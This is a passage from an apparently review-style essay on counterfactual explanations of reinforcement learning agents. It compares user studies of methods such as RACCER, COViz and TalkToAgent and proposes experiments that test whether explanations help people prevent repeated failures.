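The other 30 participants saw real screens instead of generated ones. For each original screen, a program searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The number of correct guesses fell from 19 to 14, a drop that may be due to chance, and 17% named the flaw, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The retrieved screens often differed from the originals in many ways, so participants could not tell which difference mattered. Both groups followed the same procedure and saw the same kind of chart, so the comparison is good evidence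 that the generated pictures helped. However, Olson and colleagues had tuned the flawed agent's pictures to make the changes easy to see.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in the grid world with the dragon. The study had 121 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks. For each of two agents, participants saw ten situations with counterfactual states and then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations. They were right 76.2% of the time after seeing RACCER's explanations and 70.9% after seeing GANterfactual-RL's.

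One agent went around walls to save costs, while the other chopped through them to save time. Participants who saw RACCER's explanations chose the right agent for a given goal in 53% of cases, compared with 59% for the other participants and 50% expected from guessing. They rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more actionable, which is surprising because the method is designed to find reachable states. Gajcin and Dusparic mention showing participants only the altered states, so participants may not have seen the routes that make the explanations actionable.

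In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* reported that controlled studies show counterfactuals improve people's understanding of agents and support their decisions. The results from RACCER and from Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study support the claim about understanding but not the one about decisions.

Singh and colleagues came closer to testing explanations of a failure. They showed 70 non-experts videos of the simulated agent that fails to make coffee because somebody has changed the room. Participants had to choose from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Everyone saw four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at each point.

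| What had happened | Correct with the expected state | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Someone removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Someone blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Someone removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanations helped most people, except when the agent failed because it depended on an object the recipe did not need, which is probably the cause a person would least expect. Participants with explanations took no longer than those without, and they reported less mental effort and more trust in the agent, although they had watched it fail four times.

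Unlike ACTER's participants, these people had an explanation of the failure they were diagnosing, which is probably much of the reason they did better. Their task was also easier, because they could often find the missing or misplaced object just by comparing two pictures.

### Watching the other action play out

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows people where another action would have led. COViz makes a simulated car take its second-best action at a chosen moment, then follow its policy for a few more steps. A video shows the result as a red car moving away from the original one.

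Participants judged what each of three agents prioritized, for example high speed or changing lanes. Some watched videos of four such moments for each agent, some saw bar charts of the agent's expected reward from each of these things, and some saw both. In one experiment, each of 115 people saw one of these three kinds of explanation or none. In another, each of 49 people saw all three. The table gives the average share of correct judgements.

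| What participants saw | 115 people | 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Charts of expected reward | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and charts | 64% | 63% |

The combination of videos and charts was clearly best in both experiments. Amitai and colleagues say that each did better than guessing on its own, but guessing would score 50% if the questions had only two possible answers.

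People did not prefer what helped them most, so their ratings are a poor substitute for testing what they can do. Of the 49 people who saw everything, 28 ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last. One said the combination was too confusing. In the larger experiment, the people who saw clips without any explanation had the lowest scores but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

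These experiments measured whether people understood an agent's preferences, not whether they could prevent a failure. Amitai and colleagues also found a problem that affects explanations of failure. When they chose moments using a measure like the one in HIGHLIGHTS, the car often returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos looked almost the same. They suggest changing a sequence of the agent's actions instead of only one.

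### What people like and what they learn

Psychologists have used simpler systems to study the gap between ratings and accuracy. Warren and colleagues showed 127 people an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw what would have changed the verdict, for example John drinking three units instead of five. Another saw the cause, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A third saw only the verdict. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback, then 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

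Over both parts, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with verdicts alone. Accuracy was significantly higher with counterfactual explanations than with verdicts alone, but not significantly higher than with causal explanations. People still found counterfactual explanations much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones.

With practice, people also improved on features with two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, but not on quantities such as body weight. If this also holds for explanations of agents, people may learn more from a counterfactual that replaces braking with a lane change than from one that adjusts a dose of insulin.

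Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a similar gap using the alcohol app and an unfamiliar one about chemical safety. In an experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the apps' decisions no more accurately. Gajcin and Dusparic cite this research as evidence that counterfactuals cause false confidence, but participants in this experiment were no more confident in their predictions.

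In another experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle a chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals made more accurate decisions overall, but only because they did better on the safe cases. Causal explanations worked better on the dangerous cases. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation influences people more when it mentions the bad outcome, which the causal explanation does in dangerous cases and the counterfactual does in safe ones, by describing how the person would have been over the limit.

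Every explanation of a crash concerns a bad outcome, so a counterfactual explanation describes a drive that ended safely. In dangerous cases, counterfactual explanations of this kind were less effective than causal ones. That difference comes from a follow-up analysis of 16 cases about alcohol and chemicals, so it is only a reason to test causal explanations of crashes, perhaps alongside counterfactual ones.

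Celar and Byrne also gave people apps that were always wrong. Participants went along with the wrong decisions less often, and found the explanations less helpful, in the familiar domain of alcohol than in chemical safety. Most people know something about traffic, so a passenger may notice a bad explanation of a crash, while someone who manages a less familiar system may miss one.

People can also mistake an explanation for advice. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom, and some also read that it would have predicted more if he had rented a penthouse or owned an office plant. People who read these explanations were more willing to recommend such steps. The explanations did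 not change how well people thought each factor predicted salary, so they seem to have changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary. In a second experiment, warning people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

Explanations of an agent's decisions could mislead people in the same way. After a crash, for example, someone could learn that the car would have braked if the lorry had been closer, and wrongly conclude that braking would have prevented the collision.

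Preferences also depend on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared explanations of rule-based smart environments in a study with 17 people. Participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to solve a problem, and causal explanations when they were short of time. The sample was small and the systems did not learn, but someone supervising a self-driving car with only seconds to take over may also want the cause first and the counterfactuals later.

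### When the user proposes the alternative

In most of these studies, the researchers or their software chose which alternative people saw. Olson and colleagues did not let participants explore freely because many actions left the picture unchanged. But a person who has watched a failure often has a particular question, such as why the car did not brake. Saulières describes an early method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) that starts from the user's question. It runs the action or sequence the user proposes, then continues with the agent's policy and compares the expected rewards of each type.

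*TalkToAgent* accepts such questions in ordinary language. Its example is an agent that runs two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right level. A user can propose an action, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for some time. They can also ask for a new policy, such as switching the pumps on and off by a simple rule. A language model then writes the program for that policy, and a second model checks that the program does what the user asked.

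The third option is to describe a style, such as more conservative behaviour. The software then adjusts the recorded actions $a_t$ with the formula

$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

where $a'_t$ is the new action and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it follows the old one. Suppose a pump is at 2 volts and the agent raised it to 6. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the conservative version raises it only to $2 + 0.3 \times 4 = 3.2$ volts. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an aggressive version raises it to 8. The simulator then shows how the water levels would have changed.

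In one example, the level in a tank briefly moved the wrong way before recovering, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. The simulation showed that the opposite action would have reduced the wrong-way movement in that tank but increased it in another, and made control worse overall.

The tests so far mostly measure whether the software interprets requests correctly. On 90 sample questions, the best language model chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time. This accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show that engineers who read the answers understand the agent or run the tanks any better. Singh and colleagues' method also lets users name the action they wanted, but in their experiment the researchers prepared the explanations in advance.

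Letting people propose alternatives could reduce false confidence, because someone who is sure that braking would have prevented a crash can test that belief. This helps less when people can't think of a remedy. ACTER's participants corrected fewer than one crash in five, so many of their proposals would have failed. *TalkToAgent* suggests, as future work, a version that works out the alternative from the outcome the user wants. A program could also run the user's proposal first and search for alternatives if it fails.

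### Measuring whether the failure happens again

The studies described here that used trained agents all had lay participants, and none measured whether a failure recurred after someone followed the advice. A fair test of recourse would show participants a crash and its explanation, then let them control the car from five seconds before the impact. Running the episode with its original chance events would show whether they could carry out the advice, and running it again in new traffic would show whether the advice was useful beyond that crash.

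The main measurement would be the share of new drives that end in a crash. If people crashed in 30% of drives without an explanation and in 20% with one, the explanation would prevent ten crashes per 100 drives. The group without an explanation is essential because watching a crash may by itself make people drive more carefully. Other groups could see only the cause, or only which action to change. The test should also record speed and collisions between other vehicles, since a participant could avoid crashing by driving very slowly and making others swerve.

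To detect false confidence, researchers could ask participants how likely each plan is to work and compare the answers with the simulator's results. If participants gave their plans an 80% chance on average but only half the plans worked, they would be overconfident. An explanation causes false confidence if it raises people's estimates without making their plans more successful. The study should also include some crashes that no action in the last five seconds could have prevented, to test whether participants recognise that they have no recourse.

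Explanations for developers need a different test, because developers can change the agent. One group would get recordings of failures, and another would get the same recordings with counterfactual explanations. Both groups would have the same amount of time to change the rewards or training data and retrain the agent. Researchers would then count the retrained agents' failures in new episodes. Since two training runs with the same settings can produce different agents, researchers would need to train each repaired version several times.
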